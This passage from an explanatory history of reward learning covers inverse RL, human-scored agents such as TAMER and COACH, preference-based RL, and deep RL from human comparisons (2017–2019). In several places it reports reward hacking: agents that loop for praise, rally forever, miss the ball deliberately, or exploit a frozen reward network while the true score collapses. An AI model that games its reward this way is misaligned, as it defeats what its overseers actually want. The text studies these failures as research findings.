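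The team turned to IRL to weigh those penalties, for example to decide whether an error in position mattered more than one in rotation. In 2007, they reported that flying with the weights from Abbeel and Ng's loop was often unsafe. They instead kept the idea of matching features but set the weights by hand, comparing each autonomous flight with the pilot's and adjusting the weights of the features that differed most.

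A 2008 project on parking is a clearer example. Abbeel and colleagues demonstrated driving in some parking lots and learned from the demonstrations how much weight to give factors such as reversing, sharp curves and leaving the lane. They then used the weights to plan routes through a different lot, where an exact copy of the demonstrated steering would have been useless. Slides from McGill University show three learned styles: nice, sloppy and one that penalized reversing very little.

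### The price of a demonstration

IRL required a lot of computation because most algorithms have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem every time they update their estimate of the reward, as Zhang and colleagues note. Rust's method had the same drawback. In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller had introduced a shortcut that estimates future values directly from the frequencies of observed choices. Most early IRL algorithms also required an accurate model of the environment.

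Someone also had to choose the features. Abbeel and Ng could list the features that mattered on a simulated highway, but they described learning nonlinear rewards and constructing features automatically as open problems. Ratliff and colleagues began adding features automatically in 2007. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can be trained using the same difference between observed and expected behavior.

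Faster computers and better features can't help when nobody can demonstrate the task. Few people can fly a helicopter upside down, and even a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by hand. People also don't always want a machine to behave as they do. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study which suggests that people want their autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. People who can't demonstrate the behavior they want can usually still say which of two attempts was better, and some researchers had already begun to train machines on such comparisons.

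## Comparing behaviors before deep learning, 2001 to 2017

Some researchers asked people to watch a program attempt a task and reward or punish it with a numerical score. Others asked people to watch two attempts and pick the better one. The people who gave scores used them in ways that didn't fit the assumptions of ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Rewards from a crowd

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a software agent in LambdaMOO, an online community where people talked and acted through text. The agent took actions on its own initiative and used standard reinforcement learning, with users' rewards and punishments as the reward signal. After five months, it had learned nontrivial preferences held by a number of users. By then, 254 users had given it 3,171 rewards and punishments, an average of about 12 per user, which is very little for a program that learns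 by trial and error.

In 2006 Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train an agent to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. The agent added the trainer's scores to the rewards from the environment and tried to maximize the total. Trainers gave more praise than criticism. Many used the scores to guide the agent's next action as well as to judge its past ones, for example by rewarding an ingredient that it hadn't picked up yet. An agent that treats every such score as feedback on past actions credits the wrong action. Agents learned faster when Thomaz and Breazeal gave trainers a separate way to point at objects.

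### Why scores don't add up

The habit of praising more than scolding causes trouble for a program that adds up its scores. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot gives +1 when it moves from the depot onto the ramp, +1 when it continues to the door, and −0.5 when it turns back. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering the parcel is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. But the robot could also go up the ramp and back down forever. If V is the value of doing that,

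V = 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5 + 0.9 × V)

which gives V ≈ 2.9. The robot that maximizes total praise never delivers anything, although every one of the owner's scores was reasonable.

When the owner gives +1 for stepping onto the ramp, the owner has already considered that the ramp leads to the door. An ordinary reward covers only the present step, so the learner has to add the later rewards. If a program adds later scores to the owner's +1, it counts the value of the later steps twice.

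*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) proposed a program that learns to predict the score H(s, a) that the trainer would give for action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest predicted score, without adding scores together. On the ramp, the program would continue to the door, since +1 is more than −0.5. This approach turns a reinforcement learning problem into supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples.

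In their version, the prediction is a weighted sum of features, w·f. After each score h, the program corrects the weights:

new w = w + step × (h − w·f) × f

If the program predicts 0.2 and the trainer gives 1, the error is 0.8, and the program adjusts its weights so that its next prediction for a similar action is higher. It skips this step when the trainer gives no score, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention. The predictions only have to rank the actions in the same order as the trainer's scores.

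Trainers also react slowly compared with the pace of many tasks. Knox and Stone (*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, 2009) therefore divided each score among recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each one. In one of their tasks, the program acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that a reaction takes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the trainer presses the key just before a new action starts, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

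### Tetris in three games

The first test was Tetris, in which the player places falling blocks to fill complete lines. Knox and Stone recruited nine trainers, four of whom had no background in computer science. The trainers pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. They practiced for two runs, and the researchers reported the results of the third and compared them with those of published programs that learn from the game's score.

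| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

Learning in three games is fast, but the best of the other programs eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. Knox and Stone suspected that the agent stopped improving partly because of the small, constant corrections to the weights. They also thought that a weighted sum of the features might be good enough to play Tetris well but not to predict a person's scores.

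In the other test, 19 people trained agents on mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. On average, the agents did better for the first five attempts than a conventional learner tuned for results over 20 attempts, and about equally well afterward. So a human trainer saves a lot of trial and error, which matters when errors damage a robot, but doesn't necessarily lead to a better result.

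TAMER gives the trainer the hard job of judging where each action will lead. A program that planned ahead could use simpler scores, such as a reward only for reaching the goal. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) described such programs as easier on the trainer when they worked, but harder to design. TAMER still outperformed the best of them on many complex tasks.

### Scores as comments on current behavior

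Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as an agent improved, so that the same action would earn less praise later on. Their method, TAMER, therefore used a learning algorithm that could adapt to changing scores. In 2017 James MacGlashan and colleagues built this change into their method, COACH, which assumes that a person scores an action by comparing it with what the agent normally does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference in technical terms. TAMER treats a score as a sample of how good an action is under the best policy, while COACH treats it as a sample of the *advantage* function, which measures how much better the action is than the current policy.

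With its original rewards of 10 for the door and −2 for a slip, the robot has an expected return of 7.3 if it always tries the stairs. Taking the ramp would give 9, an advantage of 1.7, so the owner praises the robot when it does. Once the robot always takes the ramp, doing so again has an advantage of zero, and the owner has no reason to say anything. Trying the stairs once would now have an advantage of −0.95. In an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, online workers' reactions to the same behavior depended on how the learner had behaved before, which suggests that people do give feedback this way.

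COACH uses the score f to change the policy directly. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and π(a | s) for the probability of the action the agent took, then

new θ = θ + step × f × (slope of ln π(a | s) with respect to θ)

COACH makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism. It uses a standard reinforcement learning update, with a person's score in place of a calculated advantage. When the owner's praise for the ramp fades, COACH still makes the ramp more likely, but by smaller steps. TAMER would lower its predicted score for the ramp, perhaps enough that the robot goes back to the stairs.

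Neither interpretation can be right for every trainer. Some trainers judge an action by its consequences, some judge whether the agent is improving, and some want to tell it what to do next. The numbers alone are not enough to determine which kind of trainer the program has.

### The case for comparisons

In research on cancer treatment, the problem was instead how to set the reward. In a 2009 study, Yufan Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose doses of chemotherapy for simulated patients. Their reward required four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the death of a patient. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues pointed out in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this number was arbitrary and that Zhao and colleagues had themselves noticed how strongly such choices affected the results. Almost anyone can say, without assigning a number to death, that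 a treatment the patient survives is better than one the patient doesn't.

Roboticists also had reasons to avoid demonstrations. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked on swarms of small robots, where the goal concerns the behavior of the whole group. An expert can't steer every robot at once and usually doesn't know what any single robot should do, but can watch the swarm and say whether it did better than last time. IRL starts from a person's demonstrations, whereas here the program produces its own attempts, so it may end up better than anything the expert could have shown it.

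According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011: Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag in France, and Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues in Germany. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli added a Bayesian method in 2012. Christian Daniel and colleagues (2014) and Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2017) worked on choosing good questions to ask people when training robots and cars.

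Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, classify this work by what the person compares and by what the program learns. People can compare:

- **Actions.** Is it better to turn left or right here? The program can use the answer easily, but the person has to foresee the consequences of both actions.
- **States.** Is this chess position better than that one? The person still has to judge what is likely to follow.
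- **Trajectories**, meaning whole runs or parts of them. The person only has to look at what happened, which is why most researchers chose this form. The program then has to work out which of the many actions in a run made it better.

The program can use the answers to learn a policy directly, a model that predicts which of two options the person would prefer, or a utility function that gives each run a number. The advantage of a utility function is that the program can use it to evaluate new runs without asking anyone.

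| Method | The judge compares | The program learns | The next question | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011 | Two actions in one state, by their results | A ranking of actions | Every pair of actions in a sample of states | Pendulum, mountain car, cancer treatment |
| Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011 | A new run with the best so far | A utility function | A run with high estimated utility that differs from earlier ones | Robots in simple environments |
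| APRIL, 2012 | A new run with the best so far | A utility function | The run most likely to be a useful improvement | Mountain car, cancer treatment |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Two short runs from one state | Probabilities of policies | Runs that differ a lot, or whose comparison should change the probabilities most | Control problems such as balancing a bicycle |
| Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Nothing; a person scores single runs | A reward function | The run whose score should change the policy most | Grasping with a robot arm |
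| Sadigh and colleagues, 2017 | Two short drives | Weights in a reward function | The pair that rules out the most weights | Simulated driving |

### Ranking actions by trying them out

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues started from a method by Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr. It samples states, tries every action in each one, and then follows the current policy to simulate the outcome. Each simulated continuation is called a *rollout*. If one action is clearly the best, the state and action become a training example for the next policy.

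This method wastes information because it discards every state without a clear best action. If two of nine actions are equally good and the other seven are terrible, the program records nothing, even though it has learned that the two are better than the seven. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead recorded every clear preference between two actions. They trained a classifier for each pair of actions, and the new policy takes the action that gets the most votes from the classifiers.

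In a pendulum-balancing task with nine actions, the old method could use 27% of the sampled states and the new one 78%. For mountain car, the figures were 15% and 54%. The new method also found a good policy more often, and its advantage grew with the number of actions. These tests show that comparisons waste less of the information in the rollouts, but ordinary numerical rewards decided which action had done better, so the tests don't show that people can supply the comparisons.

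The cancer experiment came closer to the original motive. The program chose one of four doses each month for six months. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced Zhao's scores with a rule for comparing treatments. A treatment that the patient survives is better than one that the patient does not survive. When the patient survives both, one treatment is at least as good as the other if its highest toxicity is no worse and the final tumor is no larger. Unlike a total reward, which makes every pair comparable, the rule doesn't rank two treatments if one is less toxic but leaves a larger tumor, and the program doesn't use such pairs.

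They trained the program on 1,000 simulated patients, using ten pairs of rollouts to compare each pair of doses, and tested it on 200 new ones. The learned policy had a lower death rate than any constant dose or random dosing, and no random mixture of the constant doses matched it on both toxicity and tumor size. So the number −60 was unnecessary here. But the method needed a simulator that could restart a patient from any state and try another dose, and hospitals don't have one.

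### Searching for a better run

In the method of Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, a robot performs a run, an expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and the robot uses the answer to choose its next attempt. The method had to work without a simulator, because simulating a robot swarm would have been too slow and inaccurate.

The expert's preferences proved hard to learn from the parameters of the policy. A policy might be a neural network with hundreds of weights, and a tiny change in one weight can make a robot turn right at an obstacle instead of left and end up somewhere else. The expert cares about where the robot ends up, so the program describes each run by what the robot sensed and did. It groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters, without being told what the clusters mean, and records the share of time the robot spent in each.

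The utility of a run is w·u, where u is this list of shares and w is a list of weights. The program fits the weights to the expert's answers with the method Joachims had used to rank search results.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, improved the choice of the next run. Weights fitted to past runs give a value of zero to anything the robot hasn't encountered yet, so they offer no reason to explore. APRIL considers all the weights that are consistent with the expert's answers and asks how good the better of the two runs would be on average:

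EUS(new run) = average over w of max(w·u_new, w·u_best)

EUS stands for *expected utility of selection*. In an invented example, two sets of weights are equally likely, and the best run so far has a utility of 0.5 under both. A cautious new run would have a utility of 0.6 under both. A bold one would have 0.9 under one set and 0.2 under the other, for an average of only 0.55. But if the bold run turns out to be worse, the expert can reject it and the robot keeps the old one, so its EUS is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7. The cautious run's EUS is 0.6, so APRIL shows the expert the bold run. EUS is the expected value of information applied to behaviors instead of survey questions.

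The exact average is too slow to calculate, so the program solves two ranking problems, one for each possible answer, and weights the results by a rough estimate of how likely each answer is. The shortcut has no guarantee, but in tests on artificial data it came close to a more careful estimate.

On both mountain car and cancer treatment, APRIL caught up with IRL after about 15 comparisons. IRL needed only 2 rounds for cancer and 7 for mountain car, but it started from an expert's demonstration. Answering 15 yes-or-no questions is a good alternative to giving a demonstration. However, these experiments used a formula in place of a human expert, who might get tired or change their mind. In the cancer task, the formula always ranked the run with the lower sum of tumor size and toxicity higher. Akrour and colleagues left the effect of mistaken rankings for later work.

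### Choosing what to show

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli allowed for mistakes from the start. They gave every possible policy a probability and updated it with each answer. A policy becomes more probable if the runs it produces are closer to the run the expert preferred than to the one the expert rejected. Let d₊ be the average distance from the policy's runs to the preferred run, and d₋ the distance to the rejected run. The probability of the expert's answer under that policy is

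Φ((d₋ − d₊) / (√2 σ))

This is Thurstone's Case V with distances between behaviors in place of scale values. With σ = 1, a policy at distance 1 from the preferred run and 3 from the rejected one gives the answer a probability of 92%, while a policy with the distances reversed gives it 8%. If the two policies were equally probable before the answer, the first has a probability of 92% after it.

To find a question, the program draws two policies at random according to their probabilities and runs both from the same state. It may ask about the pair if the runs differ enough, on the theory that ruling out one of two policies that disagree is useful. Or it may search for the pair whose answer should change the probabilities the most. The method's success depends on how it measures the distance between runs. Wirth and colleagues note that the Euclidean distance Wilson and colleagues used is hard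 to apply when states have many dimensions, and that finding a better measure takes a lot of knowledge of the task.

Daniel and colleagues went back to scores, but for whole runs. A person can easily see whether a robot has grasped an object well, but this is hard to measure, so a person rated some of the robot's attempts. A Gaussian process estimated the ratings of the others, and the program requested a rating only when it was likely to change what the robot did next. Ratings of 8 and 5 carry more information than a preference alone, if the person can rate consistently. Wirth and colleagues consider it an open question whether people can. In 2015, Andras Kupcsik and colleagues found in an experiment that combining comparisons and ratings worked better than using either alone.

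Sadigh and colleagues asked people which of two simulated drives they preferred. They modeled the reward as a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. Their program kept a large sample of possible weights and constructed pairs of drives to narrow it down. It scored each pair by the share of weights that the less informative answer would rule out. In simplified form, a pair whose answers would rule out 90% and 10% scores 10, and a pair whose answers would each rule out half scores 50, so the program would prefer the second pair. The researchers tested the method in simulation and with volunteers.

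This is close to what the polyhedral conjoint surveys had done with products in 2003, except that the program also had to make sure a car could drive the paths it proposed. Like the method Boutilier and colleagues had examined with rental cars, it may ask about weights that make no difference to the best choice, in this case the best way to drive. APRIL avoids this by looking for better behavior and treating accurate weights as a by-product.

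### What kept the tasks small

According to Wirth and colleagues, the leading methods typically needed between 5 and 40 comparisons on the standard test problems. Those problems are tiny. In mountain car, for example, the state is only two numbers, a position and a speed.

For larger tasks, someone first had to find a good way to describe the task. Kupcsik and colleagues taught a real robot arm to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. The robot improved steadily, but the method depended on a policy with few adjustable parameters. Ashesh Jain and colleagues had a robot plan paths for 35 household tasks, such as moving a knife near a person. Users improved its choices by picking the best of five paths, but the researchers had to supply the features that make one path better than another. Wirth and Fürnkranz learned to evaluate chess positions from the symbols with which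 experts annotate published games, such as "!" for a good move. The result came near a good hand-written evaluation, but it took 2.12 million preferences to set the weights of only 15 features.

The search for a policy was another bottleneck. Methods that adjust a policy's parameters by trial and error could usually handle fewer than a hundred parameters and needed many runs, which is slow on a real robot and wears it out. Most of the alternatives planned with a model of the environment. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) presented a method that needs no such model. They observed that the existing methods for continuous control all required a known or estimated model, which is often unavailable and hard to learn.

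The two runs being compared had to begin in the same state. Otherwise, a person might prefer one only because it had an easier start. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between runs with different starting states. This requirement ruled out most recordings of everyday activity, where no two situations are the same.

Some methods also wasted people's time. In one by Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues, the program compared policies by asking about pairs of their runs, and it had to ask again for each new pair of policies because it couldn't reuse the old answers. A utility function avoids this, especially if it gives a number to each step and adds them up:

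U(run) = U(s₀, a₀) + U(s₁, a₁) + … + U(sₙ, aₙ)

The program can fit U to comparisons of whole runs and then use it like any other reward, with whatever reinforcement learning method works best. Every comparison helps to evaluate every future run. Adding up the step values is safe here, unlike adding up a trainer's scores, because the program chooses the values so that their total agrees with the person's judgment of the whole run. This assumes that the value of a run is the sum of the values of its steps, which fails if, say, the person dislikes jerky movement and the state doesn't record how the robot was moving a moment ago.

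People gave the judgments in the experiments with robot arms, household paths and annotated chess games, but on the standard test problems a program usually gave them by comparing hidden numerical rewards. This made the tests easy to run and repeat, but they couldn't test the main argument for using comparisons, that people find them easier and answer them more reliably. Researchers also changed the details of the test problems from paper to paper, so Wirth and colleagues could not say which method was best. By the time their survey appeared, Christiano and colleagues had replaced the hand-made features with a deep neural network, which required hundreds of comparisons per task instead of dozens.

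## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017 to 2019

By 2017 deep neural networks had learned to play Atari games from screen pixels, but they still needed the game's score as a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the score with a second neural network trained on people's comparisons of short video clips. Because this network also worked from pixels, nobody had to list the features that make one clip better than another.

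### Why safety researchers wanted a learned reward

Christiano and Leike, who worked on safety at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, were concerned that many goals are hard to write down. For example, it isn't clear how to define a reward for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a robot given a rough approximation may maximize it while scrambling the egg badly. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), warned that getting a complex goal slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behavior, and presented the method as a step toward not having to write goals by hand.

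Demonstrations don't help with tasks that nobody can perform, and a trainer can't score everything a deep reinforcement learning program does, because the program may need thousands of hours of practice. Researchers therefore planned to learn a reward function from a small number of human judgments and use it to reward the program during practice.

### Three processes at once

The method runs three processes in parallel:

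1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behavior and shows them to a person.
3. The program trains the reward network on the person's answers.

The reward function keeps changing while the agent learns from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore used policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and had already worked with changing rewards.

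Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards the pairs that the person couldn't compare. It requests comparisons most often at the start, when the reward network is untrained, and gradually requests fewer. It can't stop requesting them early, because the agent reaches situations that no earlier clip showed as it improves.

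### Turning comparisons into rewards

For each moment in a clip, the network predicts a reward r̂. The program adds up these predictions over each clip and puts the two sums into the Bradley–Terry model:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ₁ r̂) / [exp(Σ₁ r̂) + exp(Σ₂ r̂)]

If the sums are 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is e³ / (e³ + e²) = 0.73. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes no matter how obvious the right answer is. This lowers the probability to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71.

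The allowance matters more when the two sums are far apart. If they are 12 and 2, the plain formula gives the second clip a probability of about 0.00005. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the worker's choice, so a worker who chose the second clip by hitting the wrong key would add about 10. The network might distort many other predictions to reduce that loss. With the allowance, the probability can't fall below 0.05, so no answer can add more than 3.

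Suppose the person picks the first clip when the sums are 3 and 2. Without the allowance, the slope of the log-likelihood is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 for every moment in the first clip and −0.27 for every moment in the second. This is the Elo update again, except that every moment in the winning clip gets the same credit. One comparison can't show which moment the person liked. But if clips in which the robot falls keep losing and have little else in common, the network can learn to give falls a low reward.

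Comparisons of equally long clips also can't determine the zero of the scale, since adding 1 to every predicted reward raises both sums equally. The program therefore shifts the rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed standard deviation. Adding a constant to every reward could change the delivery robot's best route, because its routes took different numbers of steps. The shift does no harm here, because Christiano and colleagues had removed all episodes of varying length. They had removed them because stopping a game when the player dies reveals that dying matters.

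They also trained three reward networks instead of one, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their normalized predictions. To choose which clips people would compare, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most. If the three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer the first clip, the program is likely to select that pair. If all three probabilities are 0.5, it probably won't, because all three networks rate the clips as about equally good.

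### Eight robots and seven games

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent. Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For the Atari games, they had to play for five minutes before judging. The researchers asked them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and gave them a short guide to what counted as better. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. Because the judges were mostly applying the researchers' goal, these tests show little about learning what the judges themselves wanted.

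For comparison, the researchers also ran the method with synthetic answers, in which a program always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic answers, it worked slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behavior that usually leads to success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient on every task except Ant, a four-legged robot. They did much better than synthetic answers there, where the contractors' instructions to prefer an upright robot turned out to help.

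The seven Atari games were harder. The contractors answered 5,500 questions per game, and their answers usually worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic answers.

- **Beamrider and Pong:** 3,300 synthetic answers matched or came close to training on the score.
- **Seaquest and Qbert:** synthetic answers eventually came near that level, but more slowly. With human answers, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.
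- **Space Invaders and Breakout:** the agents improved a lot but never caught up.
- **Enduro:** human answers beat training on the score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car in this racing game, so it seldom earns any points, but the judges rewarded it for getting closer.

Each result with human answers came from a single training run, so small differences from the synthetic results mean little. The more important result is that the method needed little human time. People took three to five seconds per answer on average, and no task needed more than about five hours of their time. On Atari, 5,500 pairs of clips cover only about half a percent of the agent's 50 million steps. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing, so asking even fewer questions wouldn't have saved much money.

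### The backflip

The method is most useful for tasks that have no reward function. One of the researchers taught Hopper to do backflips by answering about 900 questions in less than an hour, while the agent practiced for about 70 simulated hours. The agent learned to flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, which worked but produced a much less elegant flip.

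Two other new behaviors took similar effort. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent playing Enduro learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it. These examples show that people can teach a goal they recognize but would struggle to define. However, the researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by eye.

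### What happened when they removed parts

Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with parts of the method removed or changed, using synthetic answers.

On some tasks, asking about pairs on which the networks disagreed led to worse performance than asking about random pairs. The researchers called their measure of uncertainty a crude approximation and said that a program should ideally choose questions by the expected value of information, as decision analysts and APRIL had done. Disagreement among three networks doesn't show whether an answer would change what the agent does next. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) still listed better question selection as an important research challenge.

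Asking people to judge clips only at the start of training failed badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept up the same rally forever. The reward network had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explained in *Learning through human feedback* that once the answers stop, the network must estimate the reward in situations nobody has judged, and the agent learns to seek out situations where the estimate is too high.

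**Scores in place of comparisons.** In this version the reward networks learned from the exact total reward of each clip. Although a total carries more information than a choice, comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where reward sizes varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither version was consistently better. People also found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

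On the robot tasks, the networks learned much more from a comparison of two clips than from a comparison of two single frames. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which this proportional relationship held.

### What was new and what was inherited

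Most parts of the 2017 algorithm had appeared before. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it followed the same basic approach as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag. The comparison of short segments came from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, and asking for human feedback where the reward estimate is uncertain resembled the work of Daniel and colleagues. The formula for the probability of each answer dates from the 1920s.

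Christiano and colleagues scaled preference learning up to more complex tasks. Akrour and colleagues had worked with up to four degrees of freedom and a reward that was a weighted sum of hand-made features. The new tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom or used raw images. People also compared clips instead of whole runs, so the work took less than ten times as much human time as Akrour's, even with about a hundred times as many comparisons.

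They also dropped the requirement that both runs start in the same state. They instead told judges to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left, and consider only what happened in the clip. This approach relies on judges following the instruction.

### Adding demonstrations

In some games, an agent learns almost nothing from comparisons alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to make a long series of precise moves before earning any points. An untrained agent never gets that far, so all its clips look equally bad. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore first trained the agent to imitate an expert game tester, who had recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. In one version, the program also generated comparisons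 automatically by assuming that the expert's clips were better than the agent's early ones.

The table gives approximate scores after training with synthetic answers. The last column is for an agent that had the same demonstrations and could see the true score.

| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations | True score and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
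| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | Much lower | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert, and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played poorly. Combining demonstrations with preferences beat pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games, but usually scored far below the expert.

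In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to surface. One reason is that comparisons didn't convey how much more bringing divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies. A judge comparing rewards of 11 and 10 gives the same answer as when comparing 100 and 10. Thurstone had estimated the size of such differences from inconsistencies in people's judgments, but a synthetic judge's answers are always consistent.

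Human judges produced better results than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons, close to the rate assumed in the allowance for random answers, and in most games these mistakes did little damage. Their attempts to be helpful did more damage. In Pong and Breakout they favored clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent sometimes missed on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Thomaz and Breazeal's trainers had caused a similar problem in 2006 by rewarding what they hoped the agent would do next.

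Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward network could be used to train a new agent. For each game, they froze the best network and used it to train an agent from scratch. This was not significantly better in any game than training the network and agent together, and it was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the network wrongly rated highly. When people kept answering questions during training, they could mark such behavior as bad soon after it appeared, so the exploits didn't last.

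This is good evidence for continued feedback, at least in games where a judge can see that something has gone wrong. It also means a reward network that has trained one agent successfully may still be unsafe to maximize. Ibarz and colleagues also stopped choosing questions by disagreement, because it did no better than random choice and slowed training.

### Bowling with Deep TAMER

Some researchers kept the older approach, in which a trainer scores the agent as it acts. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) gave TAMER a neural network so that it could work from images. To reduce what the network had to learn from people, they first trained part of it without feedback to compress two game screens from 51,200 numbers to 100. The program also stored every score and trained on it repeatedly, because a trainer gave only about 1,000 scores in a session.

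Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling, in which deep reinforcement learning programs had scored only between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes, and six of the nine ended up playing better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same game images.

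Warnell and colleagues pointed out that the 2017 comparison method needed about 10 million steps in a simulator, while theirs needed a few thousand steps and an ordinary laptop. This is an advantage for a robot that has no simulator. But bowling suits a program that doesn't plan ahead, because the pins fall a few seconds after each throw. The trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell before scoring a throw, so the researchers spread each trainer's score over the previous four seconds of play.

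### Learning from ranked failures

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) asked whether a program could learn from only bad demonstrations. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning tends to reproduce a bad demonstrator's mistakes. Their method, T-REX, searches for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

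Suppose three demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, show a robot walking 1, 2 and 3 meters before it falls. A robot trained to imitate them would walk about 3 meters at best. A reward for distance fits the ranking and implies that 10 meters would be better. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make all three demonstrations equally good. But another reward may fit the ranking too. If the robot also stayed up longer whenever it walked farther, a reward for staying upright would fit just as well, and the robot could earn it by standing still.

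T-REX starts with about a dozen ranked demonstrations. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so the program cuts thousands of pairs of shorter clips from them and assumes that a clip from a better demonstration is better. That assumption is sometimes wrong, but it provides enough data to train a reward network with the same formula as in 2017. An agent then trains on the finished reward, without anyone being asked for more comparisons.

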